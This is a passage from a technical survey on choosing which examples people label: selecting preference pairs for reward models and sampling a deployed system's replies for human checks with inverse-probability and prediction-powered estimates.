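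Finally, a strong pretrained model may have little to learn from the labels. With repeated answers, the gap between the best and worst rules in the Amazon study was between 4 and 5 points for two of the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B, but only about 1 point for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, choosing the most uncertain examples improved on random choice by 0.08 points. A large model can already identify a positive film review, so the examples mostly show it which label names to use, and almost any 20 examples will do that. But selection isn't always worthwhile for small models either, as the smaller of Google's two models gained nothing from the expert labels. Selection probably helps most when a model can learn the task but hasn't yet done so. That may be truer of a company's own unusual categories than of the public datasets in most of these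 experiments.

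## Choosing which pairs of answers people compare

Many language-model tasks have no single correct answer to use as a label. If a customer asks why a parcel is late, dozens of replies would be acceptable, and most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write the best one. Developers therefore often collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The selector must then choose both the prompts and the two answers to show for each.

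### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a score for quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build one. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with one that produces a single number, the reward $r$. People never supply this number themselves. The Bradley-Terry formula connects it to their choices:

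$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

An answer with a reward of 2 should win 73% of comparisons with an answer with a reward of 1. If the rewards differ by 4, the answer with the higher reward should win 98% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't show whether two answers are both good or both bad.

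The developer can then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. If the developer can't train the language model, neither method is possible, but the developer can still use a reward model to pick the best of several answers the language model writes.

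### When the writer or the reward model is closed

In the simplest case, a closed model writes the answers and the developer owns the reward model. Most rules for selecting pairs still work, because they need only the text of the answers and the developer's own rewards. The main exceptions are rules that use the closed model's probabilities. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) mentions one by Muldrew and colleagues that uses the language model's entropy and the preferences implied by its probabilities under DPO.

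The reward model may be closed too, for example if a vendor scores answers as a service or if the developer asks a closed language model to judge them. What the selector can compute then depends on whether it gets a score or only a verdict:

| Reward model | Pairs with nearly equal rewards | Pairs on which a committee disagrees | Pairs with a large quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | Yes | Yes, with several versions of it | Yes |
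| Closed, returns a score | Yes, with one model call per answer | Only with several closed models or prompts | Yes |
| Closed, returns only the better answer | Roughly, from repeated verdicts | Votes only | No, since a unanimous vote doesn't show the size of the gap |

A selector that sees only outputs can subtract one numerical score from another, as it could with the outputs of Kirsch's regression models. But different vendors' scores may use different scales, and the developer would need some human comparisons to turn them into probabilities. A language-model judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so it is worth getting a verdict on each pair in both orders.

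All four selection studies below used a reward model that the researchers could train, so the entries for closed reward models follow from the formulas, not from experiments. Another drawback of a closed reward model is that new labels can't improve it, so they have to be used to train something else. A developer could use the comparisons to train a small reward model on public embeddings, then use that model to choose further pairs.

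### Three rules and three different pairs

For example, a committee of three reward models might score three pairs of replies about a late parcel. In the tone pair, one reply is a formal apology and the other is a chatty one with the same information. In the refund pair, one reply offers a refund and the other a replacement. In the rude pair, one reply is helpful and the other blames the customer. The table shows each model's score for the first reply minus its score for the second.

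| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average gap | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Refund | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Rude | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.009 |

A near-tie rule picks the tone pair, whose average gap is closest to zero. A committee rule picks the refund pair, where the models disagree most, as measured by the BALD score from earlier. A gap rule picks the rude pair. If the selector had only the models' votes, it couldn't distinguish the tone pair from the refund pair, because both split 2–1.

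The mathematical argument for comparing near-ties is that their labels are the hardest to predict. If $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins, the information one comparison gives about the gap between the answers' scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.018, or 14 times less, for a gap of 4. Near-ties are also the pairs where a small correction to the reward model can change which answer it prefers.

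But the tone pair may be a tie because customers differ in how much they like chatty companies. If the true gap is 1, a majority vote of about 11 people will find the better answer 95% of the time. If the gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,100 people. If the gap is zero, no number of labels will identify a better answer, because even if everyone answers sincerely, the next person is as likely to disagree as to agree.

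Before buying many labels for pairs that the reward model predicts are near-ties, a developer can check whether the choices are just a matter of taste by having two people independently label the same 100 pairs. If they are, and opinion is evenly split, the two people will agree on about half the pairs. If they agree on 85, most of the pairs have a better answer that the reward model hasn't yet learned to recognise, so labelling more of them makes sense.

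The gap rule has the opposite weakness. The committee already predicts that the helpful reply will beat the rude one about 98% of the time, so a person's label will add almost no information to the reward model. The pair can still be useful for training a language model, which learns from the contrast between the two texts. For that purpose, the quality of the pair matters more than having a person label it.

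### Near-ties that more labels can settle

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from near-ties but add a measure of how much the reward model still has to learn. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the reward gap. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the reward model already knows which answer is better, even if it doesn't know by how much. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the highest value of

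$$\text{score} = \text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

If the half-width is twice the standard deviation of the three models' gaps, the scores in the example are 0.28 for the tone pair, 3.44 for the refund pair and −2.37 for the rude pair, so the rule picks the refund pair. It would pick the tone pair, whose two replies the models score as nearly equal, only if the models' gaps for that pair varied much more.

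Their theoretical result compares this rule with one that looks only at the width of the interval. Imagine $d$ unrelated kinds of pair. In all but one kind, the reward gap is 1, and in the last it is a small number $\epsilon$. The width-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly. It can't stop until the hardest kind has had enough labels, which takes about $1/\epsilon^2$, so every other kind gets about as many. The greedy rule drops each easy kind once its interval no longer includes zero. The totals grow as

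$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for the width-based rule, and }\; d + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for the greedy rule,}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 kinds of pair and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200.

The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie, which is a serious restriction for human preferences because the $1/\epsilon^2$ term grows without bound as the gap shrinks. Every pair's score also eventually falls below zero unless the pair is a true tie, so given enough labels, the greedy rule would select almost only pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. A developer could prevent this by capping the number of labels for each kind of pair.

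Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm and prove that the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any method could need. The constant is about 2.8 if no reward gap exceeds 3, but about 51 if gaps can reach 6. The proof requires that the final labels not depend on earlier ones, so the algorithm must end by collecting fresh labels for all the pairs it has chosen. The version Zhao and Jun tested skips this step.

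The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's collection of comparisons between more and less helpful or harmless answers. A small open model, Gemma 2, turned the answers into embeddings, and a linear reward model learned from them in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately when the greedy rule chose its training pairs than when they were chosen at random or by four other rules. A rule that looked only for near-ties did poorly at first but nearly matched the greedy rule later. The results are given in a chart, so it isn't clear how many labels the greedy rule saved.

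They also used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers written by another model, Qwen2.5-7B, for each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule had a higher average score than all five alternatives, although some of the margins were small enough to be chance. This use is the best suited to cases where only the writing model's outputs can be seen, since it needs only the text of the eight answers. But the selection rule needs internal access to the reward model, because it calculates the intervals from the training data and the linear weights.

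An experiment with artificial data shows why choosing only near-ties is risky. Of 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties, and these all tested the same underlying feature. The near-tie rule used most of its labels on those 40 and so gave little information about the other 60, most of which would have been easy to settle. It did far worse than every other rule, including random choice.

### Large quality gaps and the one-sixth claim

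Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the gap rule on a much larger scale. For each prompt, their system works as follows:

1. Thirty open language models each write an answer.
2. A committee of small networks, all reading the same frozen language model's representation, predicts each answer's reward. The average is the estimate, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.
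3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. A judge says which of the two is better.
5. The committee trains on the new comparisons before the next batch of prompts.

They introduced two rules for step 3. DRTS draws two plausible sets of rewards from the committee, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 ± 0.5, B has −1 ± 0.5 and C has 0 ± 2.5. A and B have the largest expected gap, at 3. But the gap between A and C could be as large as 5, compared with 4 for A and B, so DeltaUCB compares A with C. Both rules therefore still explore answers whose rewards are uncertain.

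In step 4, a large language model, not a person, judged the answers. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues' claim of equal or better results with one-sixth of the data is therefore about labels from a model. They plan to add an interface for human labels.

They used the pairs to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters by DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model for several rules. The first score is the average of four tests of maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. RewardBench 2 is a test of reward models.

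| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best answers | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Judge's best and worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

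For fine-tuning, DRTS and DeltaUCB did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000, so they needed at most one-sixth as many. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its small lead for reward models is within the range Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Comparing two likely winners also did badly, because two good answers differ little in quality and a language model learns little from the difference.

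The rule that used no labels gave the best fine-tuned model. It always counts an answer from Qwen's large model as better than one from its tiny model. Its lead came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality, and DRTS was slightly ahead on the other three tests combined. The rule also worked badly for training reward models, possibly because a reward model can learn to detect which Qwen model wrote a text instead of how good the text is. When the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, the rule lost much of its advantage, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best.

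Still, this result makes it hard to interpret the one-sixth figure as a reduction in human labelling. When the gap is large enough, the label is predictable, and a developer may not need to pay anyone for it. It would be more useful to have people check a sample of these pairs, especially in a specialist field where the larger model may not be the better one.

DRTS and DeltaUCB use only the text that the thirty models write, so closed models could replace those thirty. Both methods also need each committee member's reward, or at least the average and spread of the rewards. At the prices assumed earlier, generating thirty short answers to each of 10,000 prompts would add about $30 to the cost with GPT-6 Luna or $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Thirty answers from one closed model would probably be more alike than answers from thirty different models, leaving smaller gaps to find.

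### Asking only about disputed prompts

ActiveUltraFeedback asks for one comparison on every prompt. AERO also decides which prompts deserve a label, and it uses all three rules for different jobs. The language model in training writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of a committee of reward models votes for its favourite. Vote entropy measures how divided the votes are. The algorithm then divides each batch of prompts at the point that best separates high vote entropy from low:

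1. If the votes are divided, it picks a random member's favourite answer and pairs it with the answer whose reward gap to that favourite varies most across the committee. It asks the outside judge to compare them.
2. If the votes mostly agree, it picks the pair about which the committee is most confident and uses the committee's own preference as the label.
3. Before choosing either kind of pair, it removes those that look like ties. In practice, these are mostly pairs for which the members' probabilities lie between 0.29 and 0.71, or a reward gap of less than about 0.9.

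In the parcel example, AERO would discard the tone pair, send the refund pair to the judge and label the rude pair with the committee's own guess. The committee trains only on the judge's labels, because otherwise it would learn from its own guesses. The language model trains on both kinds of label.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which collects a comparison of two fresh answers to every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses a committee and generates some of its own labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of labels from the judge.

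| Model in training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least about as well. A more useful comparison is with a version that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but chose them at random. On the smaller Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate over three runs than this version at every label budget. This is good evidence that choosing prompts by disagreement selected those where labels helped most, at least with this judge.

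The judge was again a model, a reward model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so even the tone pair, which is a matter of taste, has a definite winner. Turning off the filter for ties made only a small difference, but this is weak evidence of how useful the filter would be with people, whose labels on such pairs can be close to random. The filter could also do harm, because a reward model that hasn't learned to tell two kinds of answer apart may give them nearly equal rewards. If every member does so, AERO will discard a pair that a person could have settled at once.

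AERO has the same weakness as the earlier schemes that let a model label the examples it is sure of. If every member of the committee prefers long answers, the language model will learn to write longer answers unless people check a sample of the pairs on which the committee agrees.

AERO reads only the text of the answers when it chooses pairs, but it also needs each committee member's rewards and the ability to train both the committee and the language model. If only the language model's outputs are available, a developer could keep AERO's routing and use the resulting reward model to choose among them. Singhal and colleagues did not test this version.

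### Comparisons from a real crowd

For years, developers have used committees to measure how uncertain reward models are. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) traces the practice to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and lists Gleave and Irving (2022) among later examples.

Zhou and Biyik instead train one reward network and describe its uncertainty with a probability distribution over 200 numbers that control all its weights. An extended Kalman filter updates this distribution after each comparison. The selector can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the distribution without training each one separately. Their method, PreferenceEKF, ran about five times faster than a committee of five separately trained networks. PreferenceEKF needs full access to the reward model's weights, so it can't work with a closed reward model.

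One study tested selection on pairs of short movement sequences from simulated robots, where a labeller says which sequence is better. Its selector used information gain, which is BALD applied to comparisons. The study covered 12 tasks, with 60 label requests each from a pool of 150,000 pairs. In the main experiments, the labels came from the simulator's own scoring, and about 5% to 15% of them were wrong.

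With these artificial labels, active selection clearly helped the committee of five networks. PreferenceEKF did well even with randomly chosen pairs, and active selection improved it so little that the difference could be due to chance. When Zhou and Biyik selected pairs by entropy or by the variance of the predicted winner instead of by information gain, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random pairs.

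They then replaced the simulator's labels with comparisons from a crowd of real people. None of the five methods they tested did better with active selection than with random choice, including the committee of networks that had gained so much with simulated labels. None learned to predict the crowd's preferences well, either. This is a more direct test of human labels than ActiveUltraFeedback or AERO offers, but it used robot movements and small networks, so the result may not apply to text.

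Zhou and Biyik think this probably happened because the crd labellers wanted different things. Suppose 60% of the labellers prefer a fast robot and 40% prefer a steady one. A reward model that gives each sequence one score can at best learn that the fast robot wins 60% of the time. If an active selector keeps choosing pairs that differ in speed and steadiness, the answers then mainly show which labeller happened to respond. Careless labels could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

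A developer who records which person made each comparison could distinguish groups with different tastes, because people with consistent tastes will give consistent answers to similar pairs. The developer could also use these records to train a separate reward model for each group. But 60 labels from ten people is only six each, so identifying the groups would probably take more labels than active selection was expected to save.

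## Choosing which outputs of a deployed system people check

People also label the outputs of systems that nobody is retraining. Suppose a shop uses a closed language model to reply to customers. Its staff can't read every reply, so a selector picks some for them to mark as acceptable or as failures. The best selection depends on whether the shop wants to catch bad replies, estimate how often they occur, or train software to detect them.

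### Three aims for the same reviewers

Suppose the system writes 10,000 replies in a week, and an uncertainty score flags 1,000 of them. Failures make up 20% of the flagged replies and 0.5% of the other 9,000, so there are 200 + 45 = 245 failures, or 2.45% of all replies. The shop doesn't know any of these failure figures, and its staff have time to read 200 replies.

Reading only flagged replies would catch the most failures, about 40 compared with about 5 in a random sample. But it would leave the other 9,000 replies unchecked, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

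Training an automatic checker, a classifier that predicts whether a reply is a failure, calls for a different choice of replies to label. Five failures from a random sample are too few to learn from. Forty from the flagged replies are better, but they leave out the kinds of failure that the uncertainty score misses. This is ordinary active learning with the checker as the model being trained, so it makes sense to choose varied replies on which several versions of the checker disagree. Replies on which careful people would disagree add very little to the checker's training, but they still have to be included when estimating a failure rate.

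The table shows the results of dividing the staff's 200 labels between flagged and unflagged replies in different ways. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated failure rate and the true one, after the correction explained below.

| Flagged replies read | Unflagged replies read | Failures found, on average | Failures as a share of replies read | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
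| 200 | 0 | 40.0 | 20% | No estimate |
| 180 | 20 | 36.1 | 18% | 1.45 |
| 140 | 60 | 28.3 | 14% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.5 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 77 | 123 | 16.0 | 8% | 0.73 |
| Random sample of 200 | | 4.9 | 2.45% | 1.09 |

Staff can find more failures with little loss of precision in the estimated failure rate. Reading 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies finds 28% more failures than the most precise split, and the estimate is almost as precise. If 140 of the 200 replies are flagged, the staff find nearly six times as many failures as in a random sample and still get a more precise estimate. If 180 are flagged, the estimate is less precise than one from a random sample.

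All of this depends on a useful flag. In their benchmark, Wang and Zhang found no uncertainty measure that was best in every setting, though hybrids of agreement and stated confidence did well in most. For tasks with a few fixed labels, Li and colleagues used real human grades to measure how accurate a language model's remaining grades became as the most uncertain ones were set aside. This is what happens when a teacher takes over the doubtful cases. Entropy over five repeated grades again had the best average rank. When they measured the size of the remaining errors instead of their number, entropy and the share of the most common grade were practically tied. These results rank the measures, but they don't show how many grades a teacher would have to check.

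### Correcting for an uneven sample

If the staff read 77 flagged and 123 unflagged replies, about 8% of what they read will be failures, more than three times the true rate. The remedy is to give each reply a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Let $e_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the selector sends it to a person, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if it does so. The inverse-probability estimate of the failure rate for $n$ replies is

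$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\xi_i\, e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

On average $\xi_i$ equals $\pi_i$, so each term averages $\pi_i e_i / \pi_i = e_i$, and the estimate equals the true failure rate on average. This holds for any selection probabilities above zero.

In the example, a flagged reply has a selection probability of 0.077, so it stands for about 13 replies. An unflagged reply has a probability of 0.0137 and stands for about 73. If the staff find 15 failures among the flagged replies and one among the unflagged replies, the estimated failure rate is $(15 \times 13 + 73)/10{,}000$, or about 2.7%.

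The selector has to choose replies at random and record the probabilities it used. If it takes the 200 highest-scoring replies, every other reply has a selection probability of zero, and no weighting can correct the estimate.

The best probabilities follow from the variance. Suppose group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all replies and has a failure rate of $p_h$. The spread of its verdicts is $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. If people label $m_h$ replies from each group, the variance of the combined estimate is

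$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{m_h}.$$

An extra label in group $h$ reduces this by about $W_h^2 S_h^2/m_h^2$. At the best split, this reduction is the same in every group, since otherwise moving a label from one group to another would help. So $m_h$ must be proportional to $W_h S_h$, and each reply's chance of selection must be proportional to $S_h$.

The spread is 0.4 for flagged replies and 0.071 for unflagged ones. Multiplying these by the groups' shares of all replies, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.040 and 0.063. Dividing 200 labels in that proportion assigns 77 to flagged replies and 123 to unflagged ones, with a standard error of 0.73 points. A random sample would need about 446 labels to be as precise, so the uneven sample needs about 246 fewer, a reduction of 55%.

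A flagged reply is 40 times as likely as an unflagged one to be a failure, but under the best rule people are only 5.7 times as likely to read it. Most of the replies they read are still unflagged, because unflagged replies are so common that a small change in their failure rate has a large effect on the total number of failures.

The shop has to guess the failure rates, perhaps from the previous week's labels, to calculate the split. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the shop assumed a rate of 0.1% for unflagged replies instead of the true 0.5%, it would read 117 flagged and 83 unflagged replies, and the standard error would rise only to 0.79 points.

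Small counts are a bigger problem. More than half the time, the 123 unflagged replies will include no failures, and the usual formula will then give a failure rate of exactly zero for that group. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4%, so the shop should use an interval designed for small counts.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, used the same idea to choose test examples one at a time, without dividing them into groups. They estimate how likely the model is to be wrong on each example with a surrogate that predicts the correct answers. To measure accuracy, the procedure is:

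1. Train the surrogate on whatever labelled data is available.
2. For each unlabelled test example, find the surrogate's probability that the tested model's answer is wrong.
3. Draw one example with a probability proportional to that number, and have a person label it.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, take a weighted average of the errors.

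This works with outputs-only access to the tested model, as long as the developer can see the surrogate's probabilities. Estimating a loss that depends on the tested model's own probabilities would require score access.

The weights are more complicated than $1/\pi_i$ because each draw removes an example from the pool. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels, drawn with probability $q_m$ from a test set of $N$ examples, the weight is

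$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If every remaining example has the same chance of being selected, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If people will label 200 of 10,000 examples, and the selector draws the first one with twice the uniform probability, its weight is 0.51. As $M$ approaches $N$, all the weights approach 1, because people have labelled almost every example and there is little left to correct.

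In tests on image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, active testing used an ensemble of networks as its surrogate. To estimate the test loss as well as random choice did, it needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In a test with a classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, choosing examples by the classifier's own entropy was worse than choosing at random. When a classifier is confidently wrong, its worst mistakes have a tiny chance of being selected, and any that are selected get an enormous weight. A random forest was the best surrogate in that test because it made different mistakes from the classifier, even though it wasn't much more accurate. Kossen and colleagues advise against relying on the tested model's own uncertainty unless there is good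 reason to trust it. The shop would probably do better with a score from another vendor's model than with its own model's stated confidence.

Kossen and colleagues also found that BALD, the disagreement score, was worse than plain entropy for testing. BALD ignores ambiguous examples, such as message A in the earlier committee example. That is sensible in training, but a system will get about half of such messages wrong, and the failure rate should include those errors.

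They describe sampling in proportion to expected loss as the best that an unbiased method of this kind can hope to achieve. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the variance formula above gives a different answer. If $p$ is the overall failure rate and $m$ the number of labels, their rule sets $m_h = m W_h p_h / p$, and the variance becomes

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, p_h(1-p_h)}{m W_h p_h/p} = \frac{p}{m}\sum_h W_h(1-p_h) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m},$$

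which is exactly the variance of a random sample. In the shop, the rule would select 163 flagged and 37 unflagged replies, with a standard error of 1.09 points.

Most of the time, the result would still look better than a random sample. In about 83% of weeks, the 37 unflagged replies would include no failures, and the estimate would be close to 2.0%. In the other weeks, a single unflagged failure would add 2.4 percentage points. Kossen and colleagues report median errors over many runs, which can hide rare large mistakes like these, although they limit their size by giving every example a minimum chance of selection. Most of their results are for cross-entropy loss, to which this calculation doesn't apply. They report similar savings for accuracy, but it would be worth checking the average error before relying on those.

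### Adding an automatic judge's verdicts

The shop could also have a second language model judge all 10,000 replies. The judge will make mistakes, so the share of replies it marks as failures may be far from the true rate. However, people can check a sample of its verdicts to find out how far. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method that does this with a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend it to samples chosen by uncertainty. If $f(X_i)$ is the judge's prediction for reply $i$ and $Y_i$ is a person's verdict, the estimate is

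$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)} \right).$$

The first term averages the judge's predictions over all the replies, and the second corrects that average using the replies that people read. If all the probabilities are equal, this is prediction-powered inference. If the judge always predicts 0, it is the inverse-probability estimate from before. Its variance is

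$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\big(Y-f(X)\big)^2\right].$$

With 200 labels for 10,000 replies, $1/\pi$ is typically about 50, so almost all the variance comes from the judge's mistakes. A very accurate judge can make 200 labels nearly as informative as thousands. But a judge that makes more mistakes than the system can make the estimate less precise. For example, if it marks all 1,000 flagged replies as failures and accepts the rest, it is wrong 845 times, while the system fails only 245 times. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the standard error is then about 2 points, compared with 1.09 if the shop ignored the judge.

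The same judge becomes useful if the shop replaces its verdicts with failure rates. If the shop predicts 0.2 for each reply the judge marks as a failure and 0.005 for every other reply, the standard error falls to 1.01 points when the replies to label are chosen at random, and to 0.73 with the best uneven split. The shop would have to estimate these two rates from replies that people have already read.

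Zrnic and Candès prove that the variance is smallest when

$$\pi(X) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2 \mid X\big]},$$

so the chance of selection should follow the size of the judge's expected error. Nobody knows that size in advance. For numerical predictions, they train a second model on past data to predict it. For a classifier with two classes, they use $u(x) = 2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is proportional to the chance of a mistake, without the square root. On the shop's replies it would again lead to 163 flagged and 37 unflagged ones.

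They avoid most of that problem by mixing the rule with uniform sampling:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x) = (1-\tau)\,\pi(x) + \tau\,\frac{n_b}{n},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of labels in the budget and $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the shop would read about 92 flagged and 108 unflagged replies, and the standard error would be 0.74 points, almost the best possible. Mixing also protects the estimate from scores that are wrongly close to zero. If a reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection and turns out to be a failure, it adds a full 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. With $\tau = 0.5$, no reply can add more than one point.

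In a deployed system, replies arrive one after another, and staff may need to decide whether to read each one before the next arrives. Zrnic and Candès allow for this. The selector can update both the judge and the sampling rule as labels come in, provided that the probability of requesting a label for each reply depends only on information available at the time. It spreads the labelling budget over the whole period, with a target of about 100 requests after 5,000 of the 10,000 replies.

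The method also estimates quantities other than averages, such as how quickly failures increase with the length of a customer's message. The best sample for estimating that rate includes more very short and very long messages, even if the judge is no less certain about them.

In experiments on public opinion surveys, census records and proteins, Zrnic and Candès report needing more than 80% fewer labels than classical inference. One experiment used real survey answers to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. Classical inference uses no predictions, so the 80% includes the benefit of having a good predictor as well as the benefit of choosing what to label. Comparing active inference with prediction-powered inference isolates the benefit of choosing what to label, which makes it the more useful comparison for a team that already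 has a judge.

Later work addresses poor uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that selecting by bad scores can give noisier estimates and wider intervals, and that scores often become unreliable when new data differ from the training data. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) search a family of smooth sampling rules for the one that gives the smallest variance, rather than assuming that the probability of checking an output should be proportional to its score. In one example, a model predicts breast cancer subtypes from tissue images, and OPAL selects which patients' true subtypes to obtain to compare demographic groups. If a shop's uncertainty score were mostly noise, a rule learned this way should be close to uniform sampling.

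### Passing uncertain verdicts to a person

Instead of correcting an average, a developer may need each verdict to be reliable. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, have a language model judge which of two answers is better and accept the verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at a rate set by the user. If the user asks for 90% agreement, the procedure is:

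1. Collect human verdicts on a random calibration set of 500 pairs, and have the judge assess the same pairs.
2. Start with a very high threshold, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds 10%.

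Suppose 300 calibration pairs are above a certain threshold, and the disagreement rate must be at most 10%. With 20 disagreements, the observed rate is 6.7% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 25, the observed rate is 8.3% but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold is too low. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the procedure was meant to succeed for at least 90% of calibration sets. On pairs of summaries, it reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, compared with only 47.5% when the threshold was chosen from GPT-4's observed disagreement rate alone, without the margin for error.

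The guarantee holds for any confidence measure that tends to be higher when people agree with the judge. A poor measure leaves more pairs for people to check, but it doesn't make the accepted verdicts less reliable. Jung and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called *Simulated Annotators*. They give the judge five different prompts, each with five examples labelled by one annotator, and average the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The table compares this measure with others for GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers and summaries.

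| Confidence measure | AUROC, chatbot answers | AUROC, summaries | Calibration error, chatbot answers (points) | Calibration error, summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.642 | 0.731 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| Stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.548 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Five prompts with random labels | 0.705 | 0.734 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.723 | 0.755 | 9.5 | 3.9 |

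A model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying verdicts people would reject, although it worked well on the factual questions in Wang and Zhang's benchmark. Asking a model how sure it is of a fact is evidently different from asking whether most people would agree with its verdict. On chatbot answers, much of the improvement in AUROC remained when the worked examples had random labels, so it came mainly from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. The real labels mattered more on summaries.

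Simulated Annotators uses token probabilities, so it needs score access. A developer who sees only outputs could count the five prompts' votes instead. The guarantee would still hold, but five votes between two answers allow only three thresholds. More prompts would allow more thresholds.

To reduce costs, Jung and colleagues use a small model as the first judge and pass low-confidence pairs to stronger ones. If the strongest model's confidence is also low, the system gives no verdict. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the three judges together gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs, and more than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper models. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 80%, they gave verdicts on 79.1%.

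People could judge the pairs that are left, although the published method doesn't include this step. For 10,000 pairs of summaries, they would label 500 for calibration and about 4,200 of the other 9,500, which is 53% fewer pairs than the full set. If the human verdicts count as correct, agreement over the whole set would be about 95%. Each calibration label is a majority vote, though, so it requires several people.

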